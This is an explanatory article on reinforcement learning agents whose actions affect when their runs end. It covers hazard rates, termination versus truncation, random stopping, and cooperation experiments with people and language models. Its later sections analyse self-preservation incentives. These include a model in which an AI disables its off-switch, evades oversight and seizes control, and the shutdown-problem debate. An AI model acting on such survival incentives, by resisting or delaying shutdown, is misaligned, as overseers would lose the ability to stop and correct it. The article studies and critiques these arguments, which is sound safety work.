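# Agents that can influence their own termination probability

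## Runs, stopping times and hazards

A cleaning robot earns one point for every minute it works. Somebody may switch it off after any minute, and from then on it earns nothing. If the robot can't affect whether it is switched off, the best it can do is clean well. If it can, by keeping the operator happy or by rolling out of the operator's reach, every point it could still earn is a reason to stay on. Researchers study agents that can influence their own termination probability in this way in AI safety and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

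If a designer ends every run at the same step, the agent can exploit that last step. Ending runs at random times removes the fixed last step, but whether this works depends on how much the agent's own actions affect the chance of stopping.

### The vocabulary of a run

At each step of a run, the agent is in some state (for instance, the robot's position and battery charge), takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each available action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out these standard definitions, along with the discount factor γ, a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point due in two steps counts for 0.81 now. The continuation value V is the expected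 discounted reward from the present step on. In the usual setting, training searches for the policy that maximizes V.

The stopping time is the step at which the run ends. It may be fixed in advance (the robot works for exactly 300 minutes) or random. For a random stopping time the most useful quantity is the hazard, written h: the probability that the run ends at the next step, given that it has not ended yet. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, use the chances of getting through successive intervals to work out how likely a patient is to live beyond a given date, and *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the relation as a formula. For an agent, the probability that the run is still going after t steps is

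S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The chance of surviving several steps is the product of the chances of surviving each step, given that the agent reached it. A robot with a hazard of 0.1 in every minute has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, chance of still being on after ten minutes. If the hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.5 over three minutes, its chance of still being on at the end is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In the extreme case of a fixed stopping time, the hazard is 0 at every step before the last and 1 at the last.

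Hazard and continuation value meet in one line. If the agent earns r now, and V′ is what it can expect from the next step on should the run get that far, then

V = r + γ(1 − h)V′

For the robot with r = 1, h = 0.1 and no discounting (γ = 1), V is 10 points. The factor (1 − h) multiplies γ, so a constant hazard has the same effect on V as heavier discounting.

### When the agent can predict the last step

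An agent has an end-of-horizon incentive when it has reason to take a gain now because it will not be running when the resulting loss occurs. A related but milder effect appears in basketball. As Dewanto and Gallagher remark, a shot from beyond half court is optimal only in the final seconds, when there is no time left to play for anything better.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem with two states and a run of T steps. In the first state, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second state for a reward of 1. The second state has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at each step. With T = 5, jumping at the first step gives a total of 1 − 4 = −3. The best policy is to wait four steps and jump at the fifth, which gives a total of 1 because the run ends before any penalty. An agent with no information about the remaining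 time cannot follow this policy, and the best one available to it is never to jump.

The same researchers then trained agents to control simulated bodies on 19 standard tasks, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They compared two versions that differed only in whether the agent received the remaining time, scaled to a number between −1 and 1, along with its usual observations. They ran each version from ten random seeds, with a limit of 1,000 steps on every task but one. The time-aware version learned more stably and outscored the other on several tasks. With γ = 0.99, the version without the time input often kept pace early on and then levelled off, for instance on the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. With γ = 1, its performance often collapsed.

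The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. A run ends early if its body drops too low. With runs limited to 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped along and then threw itself forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gains some distance and would end in a fall, but the run is over before the fall can reduce the reward. The version without a clock did not learn the dive. With γ = 1, it sometimes settled on standing still, which earned the bonus for staying upright.

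Much of the improvement comes from steadier learning rather than last-minute tricks. Without a clock, the same body position may have 900 steps of reward ahead of it in one run and five in another, and the learner averages the two. On a pendulum-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that the expected reward shrinks as the limit approaches, whereas the agent without a clock learned a constant value. Ordinary reward maximisation produced the Hopper's dive once the end was predictable, without any specific reward for diving. In a looser parallel, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models lose efficiency under perceived constraints.

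### Termination and truncation

Many time limits exist only to make training easier. The real task may be to hop indefinitely, with the 300-step limit added so that the simulation restarts often and the agent meets varied situations. For that task the dive is a mistake, and it happens because training treats the limit as a real ending.

Termination ends the task, so the learner assigns no value to anything afterwards, whereas truncation only cuts off the data, and the learner still counts the value expected after the cut. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the standard software interface between agents and their simulated environments, links termination to the state the agent has reached and describes truncation as a rather arbitrary cutoff. In sample code from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty battery terminates the run and a cap on the number of steps truncates it.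 According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a time limit that is part of the task, such as the length of a match, counts as termination, and the agent then needs to observe the remaining time.

The distinction matters because of how agents learn V. Most algorithms do not wait for a run to play out. After each step they take the reward r just received, add their current estimate of the value of the next state, s′, and move the estimate for the present state towards the sum. This use of one estimate to update another goes by the name of bootstrapping. The sum, or target, is

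target = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is 1 if the run terminated at this step and 0 otherwise, a cut included. Take an agent that earns 1 per step indefinitely with γ = 0.9, so that V = 10. After a cut the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate stays where it should. If the software marks the same cut as a termination, the target is 1 and the estimate sinks towards it.

Pardo and colleagues tested the correct treatment, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. A Hopper agent trained with this method on runs of only a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also built a task in which the agent pushes a cube to one target after another. An agent trained with the method on 50-step runs of this task far outperformed ordinary PPO in 1,000-step evaluation runs.

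For years much of the available code failed to distinguish termination from truncation. Older versions of the interface returned a single "done" signal for both, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the faulty line of code that resulted, which sets the value of the next state to zero after every "done". In July 2022 the foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm, and only one handled the two cases correctly. The interface now returns separate signals. Recent software such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) follows it, and *rl-triton* (2026) likewise sets the value after termination to zero and uses a supplied continuation value after truncation. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets the run continue past its nominal limit until the missing reward is negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most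 1, all the rewards more than 1,000 steps away are together worth less than 0.005.

How the designer records a switch-off affects what the agent learns, even though the physical event is the same. If it is recorded as termination, the agent learns that everything after it is worth zero. If it is recorded as truncation, the update credits the agent with the reward it was expected to earn afterwards, so the switch-off itself carries no penalty in learning.

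### Hazards within and beyond the agent's reach

A hazard is uncontrollable if no action of the agent can change it, such as the chance that a random power cut stops a robot. An uncontrollable hazard can still vary over time, for example if winter storms make power cuts more likely. Dewanto and Gallagher list engine failure and "someone shutting down a robot" among endings independent of the agent's actions. But a shutdown is independent only if the person's decision doesn't depend on what the robot has been doing, which is probably rare. Dewanto and Gallagher do warn that a constant discount factor may misrepresent runs whose end depends on states or actions. Whether a hazard is uncontrollable also depends on which actions are available. If the robot can reach a spare battery, it can lower the hazard from power cuts.

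A controllable hazard depends on what the agent does. The example that matters most here is an overseer who stops runs that look bad. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model such an overseer, with the passenger of a self-driving car as one of their cases. Each action adds a cost, unknown to the agent, to a running total C, and at every step the run ends with probability

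h = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where b fixes how patient the overseer is at the outset. With b = 4, the hazard is about 0.02 while the total is zero, 0.12 once it reaches 2, and 0.5 at 4. Costs can also be negative, in which case good driving makes up for earlier mistakes and the hazard falls again. If every cost is zero, the hazard is constant and the agent has no hold on it. Reward after the stop is zero, so this is termination in the strict sense.

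The agent in this model has to infer the costs from when its runs end and when they do not. Tennenholtz and colleagues built an algorithm that does this, and it performed markedly better than the alternatives they tried in driving and arcade-style games. They reasonably consider the arrangement useful, because the agent learns preferences that nobody managed to write into the reward. But the costs in their model depend on the agent's actual states and actions. If an overseer judges by appearances instead, the agent can also lower the hazard by making its behavior look better.

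An agent can control its hazard even when there is no overseer. In another of the time-limit experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a car stuck in a queue must reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in line moves it up with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking moves it up with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. The agent therefore chooses its hazard at each step. The time-aware agent learned to vary its choice with the distance and the time left. Agents without this time information learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

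A learner can't always tell the two sorts of hazard apart. Suppose every run ends after T steps and the agent has no clock. If the agent stays in its starting state for the whole run, it finds that runs end there with probability 1/T per step, but if it always leaves at once, it never experiences an ending there. Pardo and colleagues point out that leaving therefore looks like a way to avoid the stop, although the run ends after T steps whatever the agent does.

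Most theory in the field has assumed runs of fixed or infinite length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) instead define the stopping time as the first step at which the run reaches one of a given set of terminal states. The policy affects which states a run reaches, and therefore how long it lasts. They prove that the expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step. When that average is positive, a policy can raise the total by getting more reward per step or by running for longer, and training that maximises the total favours either. The Hopper's dive depended on a known last step. A random stopping time removes that known step, but it does not by itself remove the agent's influence over when the run ends.

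## The case that a random stopping time removes end-of-horizon incentives

The main argument for random stopping is that an agent can't count on escaping the consequences of its current actions if it never knows whether it has reached its last step. Game theorists developed this argument for repeated dealings between people, and it applies to reinforcement learning with little change.

### How a known last step undoes cooperation

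The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had pairs of students play a version in which each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the cooperator earns 10. In a single round, defecting always earns more, whether the other player cooperates (100 against 65) or defects (35 against 10). Players who meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects.

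If both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because there is no later round in which to punish anybody. In round nine, each player knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so the threat of punishment is empty and both defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It leaves two perfectly rational players with 350 points each over the ten rounds, when they could have had 650. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states formally that if both players know the last round, defection throughout is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by departing at any point in the game.

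For a single agent, how much of the run is affected depends on what causes the loss. The Hopper's dive affected only the end of the run because a fall reduces reward almost immediately. If the loss comes from another party's deliberate response, the problem can spread back to the first step.

### Why a constant hazard makes every step alike

Suppose the game ends with the same probability h after every round. The chance of at least k more rounds is then (1 − h)ᵏ, and the expected number of further rounds is (1 − h)/h, which is 99 for h = 0.01. Neither depends on how many rounds have already been played, so knowing the current round doesn't help an agent predict how many remain. Backward induction can't begin, because there is no fixed last round to start from.

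In the two-state problem of Pardo and colleagues, with a fixed length of five steps, the best policy was to jump at the last step, which earned 1 and avoided the penalty of 1 for each later step. If the run instead has a constant hazard of 0.2 per step, its average length is still five steps, but an agent that jumps can expect (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 further steps of penalty. Its expected total from jumping is 1 − 4 = −3 at any step, so the best policy is never to jump.

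A random stopping time also makes the agent easier to test. If the agent faces the same temptation in the same circumstances at every step, one that would give in at step 500 has equal reason to give in at step 1, where a short trial would reveal it. With a fixed length, the bad behavior may appear only in the last few steps of a long run.

A stopping time with a constant hazard follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution, and for a reward-maximising agent it amounts to ordinary discounting. Let the hazard be 1 − γ, and let the agent simply add up its rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on until the run ends at a random step T. To collect the reward at step t, the agent must first get through t − 1 chances of being stopped, so

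P(T ≥ t) = γᵗ⁻¹

If the stopping time is independent of what the agent does, the expected contribution of step t is this probability multiplied by the expected reward there, E[rₜ]. Adding up all the steps gives

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

The right-hand side is the discounted reward of an agent that runs forever. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. Dewanto and Gallagher state this identity and credit it to Puterman (1994). An agent trained with γ = 0.99 on an endless task therefore has the same objective as one that doesn't discount but faces a 1% chance of being stopped after each step.

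### The temptation test

Suppose the agent can take a gain g now, at the price of a loss L at the next step. The gain is certain. The loss arrives only if the run continues, with probability 1 − h, and the agent discounts it by γ. Taking the gain is worthwhile when

g > γ(1 − h)L

At a known last step, h is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the agent takes any gain, however large the loss it would otherwise have faced. With h = 0.01 and γ = 1, it takes the gain only if g exceeds 0.99L. An agent with no prospect of being stopped would require g to exceed L, so a small hazard leaves very little of the end-of-horizon incentive. A large hazard brings the incentive back, since the agent accepts a gain of just over half the loss at h = 0.5 and just over a tenth at h = 0.9.

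The test also shows a weakness of random stopping when losses come late. The agent multiplies a loss k steps away by (γ(1 − h))ᵏ. With h = 0.01 and γ = 1, a loss 100 steps away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its size. A designer who wants the agent to give delayed losses more weight needs a lower hazard, which means longer runs.

Losses that recur at every later step weigh more than one-time losses. In Dal Bó's game, defecting against a cooperator brings an immediate gain of 35 points. If the other player responds by defecting in every later round, a strategy called grim trigger, the defector loses 30 points per round compared with continued cooperation. When the game ends after each round with probability h = 1/2, a player can expect one further round, so the expected loss is 30 points and defecting is better. When h = 1/4, a player can expect three further rounds, so the expected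 loss is 90 points and cooperating is better. Dal Bó also used a version with 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection. This lowers the immediate gain to 25 points but keeps the loss per round at 30, so cooperation can hold even at h = 1/2.

Even when cooperation passes this test, it is only one possible outcome. If each player expects the other to defect, defecting is still the best reply under a random ending. Random stopping removes the argument that rules out cooperation, but whether the players then cooperate depends on what they expect of each other.

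### When the hazard is not constant

Many random stopping times have a hazard that changes over the run. Suppose a designer draws the length of each run uniformly from 1 to 10 steps. The run ends after step 1 with probability 1/10. If it reaches step 9, it ends there with probability 1/2, because only the lengths 9 and 10 remain. If it reaches step 10, it always ends there. With γ = 1, the temptation test gives the following thresholds.

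| Step reached | Hazard | Gain needed to make the loss worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | more than 0.90L |
| 5 | 0.17 | more than 0.83L |
| 9 | 0.50 | more than 0.50L |
| 10 | 1.00 | any gain |

So the end effect returns, even though nobody could have predicted at the start how long the run would be. It is worse for two players in a prisoner's dilemma, because both know there is never an eleventh round. Backward induction can therefore start from round ten and unravel cooperation back to the first.

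In practice, a designer may want such an upper limit. A constant hazard of 0.01 gives runs of 100 steps on average, but about 1% of them last more than 458 steps. Fewer than 1% would reach a cap at 500 steps. For an agent whose losses come one step later, the cap changes behavior only at the last step, so its effect seems small. In a game between two players, though, a cap known to both is in theory enough to undo cooperation based on threats, however rarely the game reaches it.

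A hazard can also fall over time. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the discounting result. If chance alone determines the length of a run, maximising the expected total reward is the same as maximising a weighted sum over an endless run, where the weight on step t is the probability that the run lasts at least t steps. Only a geometric length gives weights that shrink by the same factor each time. The paper also considers weights of the form 1/tᵖ. With p = 2, the hazard is 0.75 after the first step, 0.56 after the second and 0.17 after the tenth, so the temptation is greatest at the beginning. The best action in a given state may then depend on how long the run has lasted, so the paper's learning algorithm keeps a separate table of action values for each step up to a chosen horizon. With a constant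 hazard, one table would be enough.

In all these cases, the relevant hazard is the one conditional on what the agent knows. If a designer draws the length at random but leaves it in a file the agent can read, the agent is in the same position as with a known fixed length. A fixed length that the agent cannot find out works like a random one.

### Experiments with people

Dal Bó's study remains one of the clearest tests because it separates the effect of a random ending from the effect of a game's length. Raising the chance of another round also makes a game longer on average, and people might cooperate more just because they expect more rounds. He therefore compared each random-ending game with one whose fixed length equaled the random game's average. In half of the eight sessions, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game continued with probability 0, 1/2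 or 3/4. In the other half, players knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. The 390 participants, all UCLA undergraduates, earned money in proportion to their points, and no two of them met in more than one game.

In the sessions with the die, excluding the first three games of each treatment as practice, players cooperated just over 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when the probability of continuing was 1/2, and nearly 38% when it was 3/4. The comparison between a continuation probability of 3/4 and a fixed four rounds is the most relevant to the end-of-horizon incentive.

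| Round | Cooperation with the die (3/4) | Cooperation with four fixed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

In the known last round, players cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. The difference in round 1 is also statistically significant (p = 0.005), which suggests that people foresaw the problem at the end. But they did not fully apply backward induction, since about a third of them still cooperated at the start of a four-round game. Dal Bó mentions reputation as one possible reason, because if some opponents are known to return cooperation, a player can benefit from cooperating early even with a fixed end.

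The temptation test also predicted the effect of the payoffs. With a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the version where defection is more profitable and in 19% in the version where cooperation can be sustained. Even 19% is low, so many players did not cooperate when the random ending made sustained cooperation possible.

*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2025) tested the same idea in groups. In the experiment, 180 students played in groups of four and received five tokens each per round. A token paid $1 to a student who kept it, or $0.50 to every member of the group if the student invested it. Keeping a token therefore earned a student $0.50 more than investing it, but reduced the group's total earnings by $1. Some groups played until a six-sided die came up 6, which takes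 six rounds on average. The others played exactly six rounds, to match that average, or exactly 11.

All three sets of groups invested about half their tokens at first, and there was no significant difference between them in any of the first five rounds. Investment then fell in the groups with a fixed end as that end approached. In round 6, students invested an average of 1.1 tokens in the 6-round groups, 2.1 in the 11-round groups and 2.2 in the groups with the die. By round 11, the average was down to 0.5 in the 11-round groups, while it was 2.7 in the groups still playing with the die, though that last figure is rough because only three of those groups were left. Investment fell at different rounds in the 6-round and 11-round games, each time close to the known end, which is good evidence that the ending itself was responsible.

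A random stopping time has its full effect only on an agent that understands it. The games with the die had one odd dip, to 1.8 tokens in round 5. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students who expected about six rounds may have thought the game was nearly over. The chance of the game ending was the same in every round, but some players may have acted as though it were rising.

Other results are less favorable. Anderson and colleagues report that Normann and Wallace (2012) found no significant difference in cooperation between prisoner's dilemma games with known, unknown and random endings. Two earlier public-goods studies, by Tan and Wei (2014) and by Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017), also found no significant overall difference. In Tan and Wei's study, however, contributions dropped steeply near a fixed end but not near a random one, and an average over all rounds can easily hide an effect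 concentrated in the last few.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), whose survey Anderson and colleagues summarise, conclude that cooperation is generally higher with random endings and that the gap widens as people play more. In Dal Bó's own data, cooperation in four-round games fell from 32% in the first game to between 15% and 21% in the last two, while in games with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round it rose from 40% to 46%. On balance, the human evidence supports the theory about the last rounds, but is weaker on whether random endings raise cooperation over a whole game.

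### Experiments with language models

Language models don't necessarily reason backward from the last round, even though they have learned from a great deal of writing about these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in games with a known length of ten rounds. Some defected at the end. Others cooperated most of the time in the last round, compared with a typical 10 to 20% for people, and cited fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether these models value cooperation or simply don't apply backward induction. Either way, a random ending would have little end effect to remove for these models.

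In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) directly compared known and random endings in a public-goods game with 20 tokens per round. The players were models of different sizes from the older Qwen 2.5 family. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a random ending than when it described a fixed one. This difference resembles the human results. However, the model did not cut its contribution in the last round of the fixed game, even when the prompt pointed that round out, except at one setting of the sampling randomness. The smaller models treated the two endings the same. Teo concludes that the large model reacts to the general type of game and doesn't work out what the last round implies. If so, the random ending raised contributions for a different reason from the one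 the theory gives.

The size of the hazard mattered for some models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the probability of ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the hazard rose from 10% to 25%. After an opponent had exploited it, it returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time at the 10% hazard and 1.7% of the time at 25%. At 75% it always defected, as expected from the temptation test. OpenAI's models instead became more forgiving as the hazard rose from 10% to 25%.

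Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in games with 200 guaranteed rounds, after which play continued with probability 0.75 each time. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect it from the opponent. When the model chose its actions directly, or predicted only the opponent's next move, it never followed the cooperative path in the prisoner's dilemma. When it used a procedure that guessed the opponent's whole strategy and simulated the rounds ahead, it followed that path 99.5% of the time. This suggests that the prospect of future rounds restrains an agent only if the agent takes those rounds into account. The design includes fixed-length games as a control, but the scores come from rounds 190 to 200, and the game could not end before round 200, so they provide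 little evidence about the effect of the random ending itself.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* used prisoner's dilemma games that always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 to the end. That fits the idea that a hidden end works like a random one, but there was no comparison group that knew the length, so the models may simply cooperate whether or not they know when the game ends.

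### The independence condition

In the experiments with people, nobody could influence the die, and the theory likewise requires that the agent cannot influence when the run stops. The proof that geometric stopping equals discounting multiplies the expected reward at step t by the probability of reaching that step, γᵗ⁻¹, and assumes this probability is the same for every policy. If some policies keep the run going longer than others, the weights differ between policies, and the two objectives can favor different policies. The temptation test also assumes that h is the same whether or not the agent takes the gain.

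Dewanto and Gallagher give the identity only for random termination that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In the model of Mandal and colleagues, the length of each run is drawn at the start, and the learner doesn't find it out until the run ends. They point out that the equivalence with discounting no longer holds in stochastic shortest path problems, where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost and its policy affects how long that takes. Termination also depends on the agent's actions when an overseer stops runs that look bad. Even if the moment of stopping is unpredictable, the agent can gain by making a stop less likely.

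## The case that a controllable hazard creates a survival incentive

An agent has a survival incentive if it would give up some reward to lower its hazard. The simplest case is an agent that earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing afterwards. Its hazard h is the same at every step, so its continuation value at the next step equals its continuation value now. That gives V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, and solving for V gives

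V(h) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

A lower hazard h makes the value V larger. If an action lowers h and gives up little enough reward, a reward-maximising agent takes it, even though its reward function contains no term for survival.

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, V is 50.25. With no hazard, V would be 100, so a 1% chance of being stopped at each step roughly halves the agent's expected return.

### What a lower hazard is worth

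Suppose the agent can make itself safe for a single step. Its value is then 1 + γV instead of 1 + γ(1 − h)V, and the difference is

γhV

This is the chance of a stop multiplied by the discounted value the agent would lose. With the numbers above, one safe step is worth about half a step's reward.

If every step gives the same reward, one safe step is never worth more than one step's reward. A higher hazard makes termination more likely, but it also shortens the future that a safe step would protect. At h = 0.5, V is only 1.98 and a safe step is worth 0.98. A robot that has to stop cleaning for a minute to be safe for that minute therefore always loses more expected reward than it gains. A safe step can be worth more when rewards are uneven. With h = 0.1 and a bonus of 50 due at the next step, it is worth about 5.9.

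Protection that lasts is worth far more. If the agent can lower its hazard permanently from h to h′, it gains

V(h′) − V(h) = γ(h − h′) × V(h) × V(h′)

For a small cut, V(h) and V(h′) are nearly equal, so the gain is about γV² per unit of hazard removed. V is squared because the agent protects its continuation value at each step and expects to benefit at many steps. Here γV² is about 2,500, so lowering the hazard by 0.001 is worth roughly 2.5. The exact gains are as follows.

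| Hazard after a permanent cut from 0.01 | V | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 52.88 | 2.63 |
| 0.005 | 66.89 | 16.64 |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 40.74 |
| 0 | 100 | 49.75 |

Each cut in the hazard makes the next one more valuable. The first cut of 0.001 is worth 2.6 and the last is worth 9.0. Halving the hazard is worth 16.6, and removing the remaining half is worth another 33.1. If cuts of the same size require the same sacrifice, an agent that finds the first one worthwhile will keep cutting until no hazard is left.

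Temporary protection falls in between. Ten safe steps are worth about 4.8 and a hundred about 31.5. If the agent gave up reward at every step instead of all at once, it would give up a quarter of its reward to halve the hazard permanently, and almost half to remove it.

The value of removing the hazard depends heavily on the discount factor. Removing a hazard of 0.01 is worth 49.75 to an agent with γ = 0.99, 0.83 to one with γ = 0.9, and 0.02 to one with γ = 0.5. Without discounting, V is 1/h, or 100, and the value of removing the hazard has no upper limit because the agent could then collect reward forever. A designer who wants an agent to plan over long tasks will choose a γ close to 1, which also gives the agent the most to gain from avoiding termination.

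### An agent that can remove its hazard for good

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies nearly the same arithmetic to a powerful AI system that humans may shut down. At each step, the system can either continue under human control, with a fixed chance of shutdown, or "confront", which covers disabling its off-switch, evading oversight and seizing control by force. Confronting carries a one-time penalty of C, and from the next step on, the system earns its usual reward with no risk of shutdown.

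With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, an agent that confronts at once has an expected return of 99 − C, compared with 50.25 for an agent that never confronts. Confronting is therefore better if C is below 48.75. This threshold is 1 less than the 49.75 in the table because Saklakov's agent gets no reward in the step when it confronts.

That lost step matters for impatient agents. Even if C is zero, an agent facing a 1% hazard gains from confronting it only if γ is above about 0.91, and an agent with γ = 0.5 facing a 50% hazard would lose 0.33. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% hazard, the agent gains from confronting it if C is below 3.74.

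The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended the run, the agent in the main example would need a better than 51% chance of success, even if confrontation had no other cost. The model also assumes that the agent earns as much after taking control as before, but a cleaning robot that fled its building could no longer earn reward by cleaning it. The cost of confrontation is fixed, so the agent gains nothing by waiting until confrontation becomes easier. The hazard is also fixed for as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent can't make a shutdown less likely by behaving better. It can only accept the whole risk or remove all of it.

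Saklakov also claims that a misaligned agent's best policy will "almost always" be to confront at some point. By misaligned he means that the agent's reward contains no penalty for harming or disempowering humans, so C can take any finite value. His threshold doesn't support a claim that broad. In his table of examples, a misaligned agent with γ = 0.99, a hazard of 1% and a cost of 50 would lose about 1.3 by confronting. Another, with γ = 0.9, a hazard of 10% and a cost of 5, would also do better to cooperate. The threshold does support the narrower claim that, for any finite cost, a sufficiently patient agent confronts. With γ = 0.999 and the 1% hazard, the threshold rises to about 908.

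For the broader claim, Saklakov relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021), which he reads as showing that the best policy avoids shutdown for almost every reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the theorem more cautiously, as a result about "most" reward functions in a particular technical sense. He also objects to inferring that an agent will do something because it would help the agent achieve a goal. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the confrontation model, such concerns would raise C. We can infer little from a result about most reward functions about how large C is for an agent that people have trained.

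### A version without numbers

The survival incentive doesn't depend on constant rewards. A theorem by Thornley (2024), which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, instead requires only that the agent prefers what it expects if it keeps running over what it expects if it shuts down. Somebody may press a shutdown button, and the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Suppose these options lead to a press with probability 0.1, 0.02 and 0.9 respectively. Trying to prevent the press makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely, so under Thornley's conditions the agent reliably chooses that option. An agent with the opposite preference reliably tries to cause the press.

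Most of the conditions are standard consistency requirements. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. One condition is more specific and requires the agent to be indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. The agent therefore loses nothing by trying to prevent shutdown, so even the slightest preference for continuing is enough to make it try. In the numerical version, this corresponds to a cost of zero, so any positive gain justifies prevention.

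Thorstad thinks this condition is implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to continue but prefer to shut down when asked, because it cares about respecting the request or takes it as a sign that continuing would go badly. Such an agent would prefer a history in which it complied with the request to one in which it defied it.

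This objection concerns what the agent values and believes, and doesn't change the arithmetic. If the agent is rewarded only for completed tasks, defying a shutdown request lowers its reward only through the consequences. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an agent to be averse to manipulating the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that they would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to desist. But he explicitly limits his argument to shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe. An agent that would never let humanity perish might still delay a routine shutdown to finish its work.

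### Control matters more than randomness

A random stopping time and a controllable hazard often occur together, as when an overseer may intervene at any moment, but they are separate features with separate effects.

| Stopping time | Can the agent change it? | End-of-horizon incentive | Survival incentive it can act on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | No | Yes | None | A timer ends the run after 70 steps |
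| Fixed and known | Yes | Yes, if the date stays in place | Yes | The agent can reset the timer |
| Random, with a small constant hazard | No | Small | None | Someone rolls a many-sided die after each step |
| Random, with a small hazard | Yes | Small | Yes | An overseer stops runs that look bad |

Researchers in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, also treat controllable and uncontrollable termination separately. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013) covers the uncontrollable case, where the equivalence with discounting holds, with applications such as maintenance planning. From some states, the controller's best option is to stay put and wait for the end. *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications* gives the example of a company that goes bankrupt when its reserves run out, which is controllable because the way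 the company is run affects when that happens.

An agent has the same reason to postpone a fixed stopping date as to lower a hazard. With γ = 0.99, an agent that will certainly stop after 70 steps has a continuation value of 50.5, almost the same as the agent with a 1% hazard. Cancelling the stop would add 49.5 to that value, and removing the hazard would add 49.75, so the two incentives are about equally strong.

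An agent with no influence over its stopping time loses just as much from the stop but cannot act on it, so its incentive to avoid the stop is latent. If it later finds an action that affects the stop, such as a command that resets the timer, that action is immediately worth taking as long as its drawbacks do not exceed the full gain.

Randomness does change when the agent acts. Suppose the agent can cancel the stop permanently by giving up 20 units of reward, and it keeps earning reward while it does so. If the stop is due at a known date 70 steps away, the agent does best to wait until the last step to cancel. Discounting reduces the loss to about 10, so the agent's total value is about 90, compared with 80 if it cancels at once. If it instead faces a 1% hazard at each step, it does better to cancel at once, because the run may end while it waits. Cancelling at once is again worth 80, while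 waiting one step first is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 80, or 79.4.

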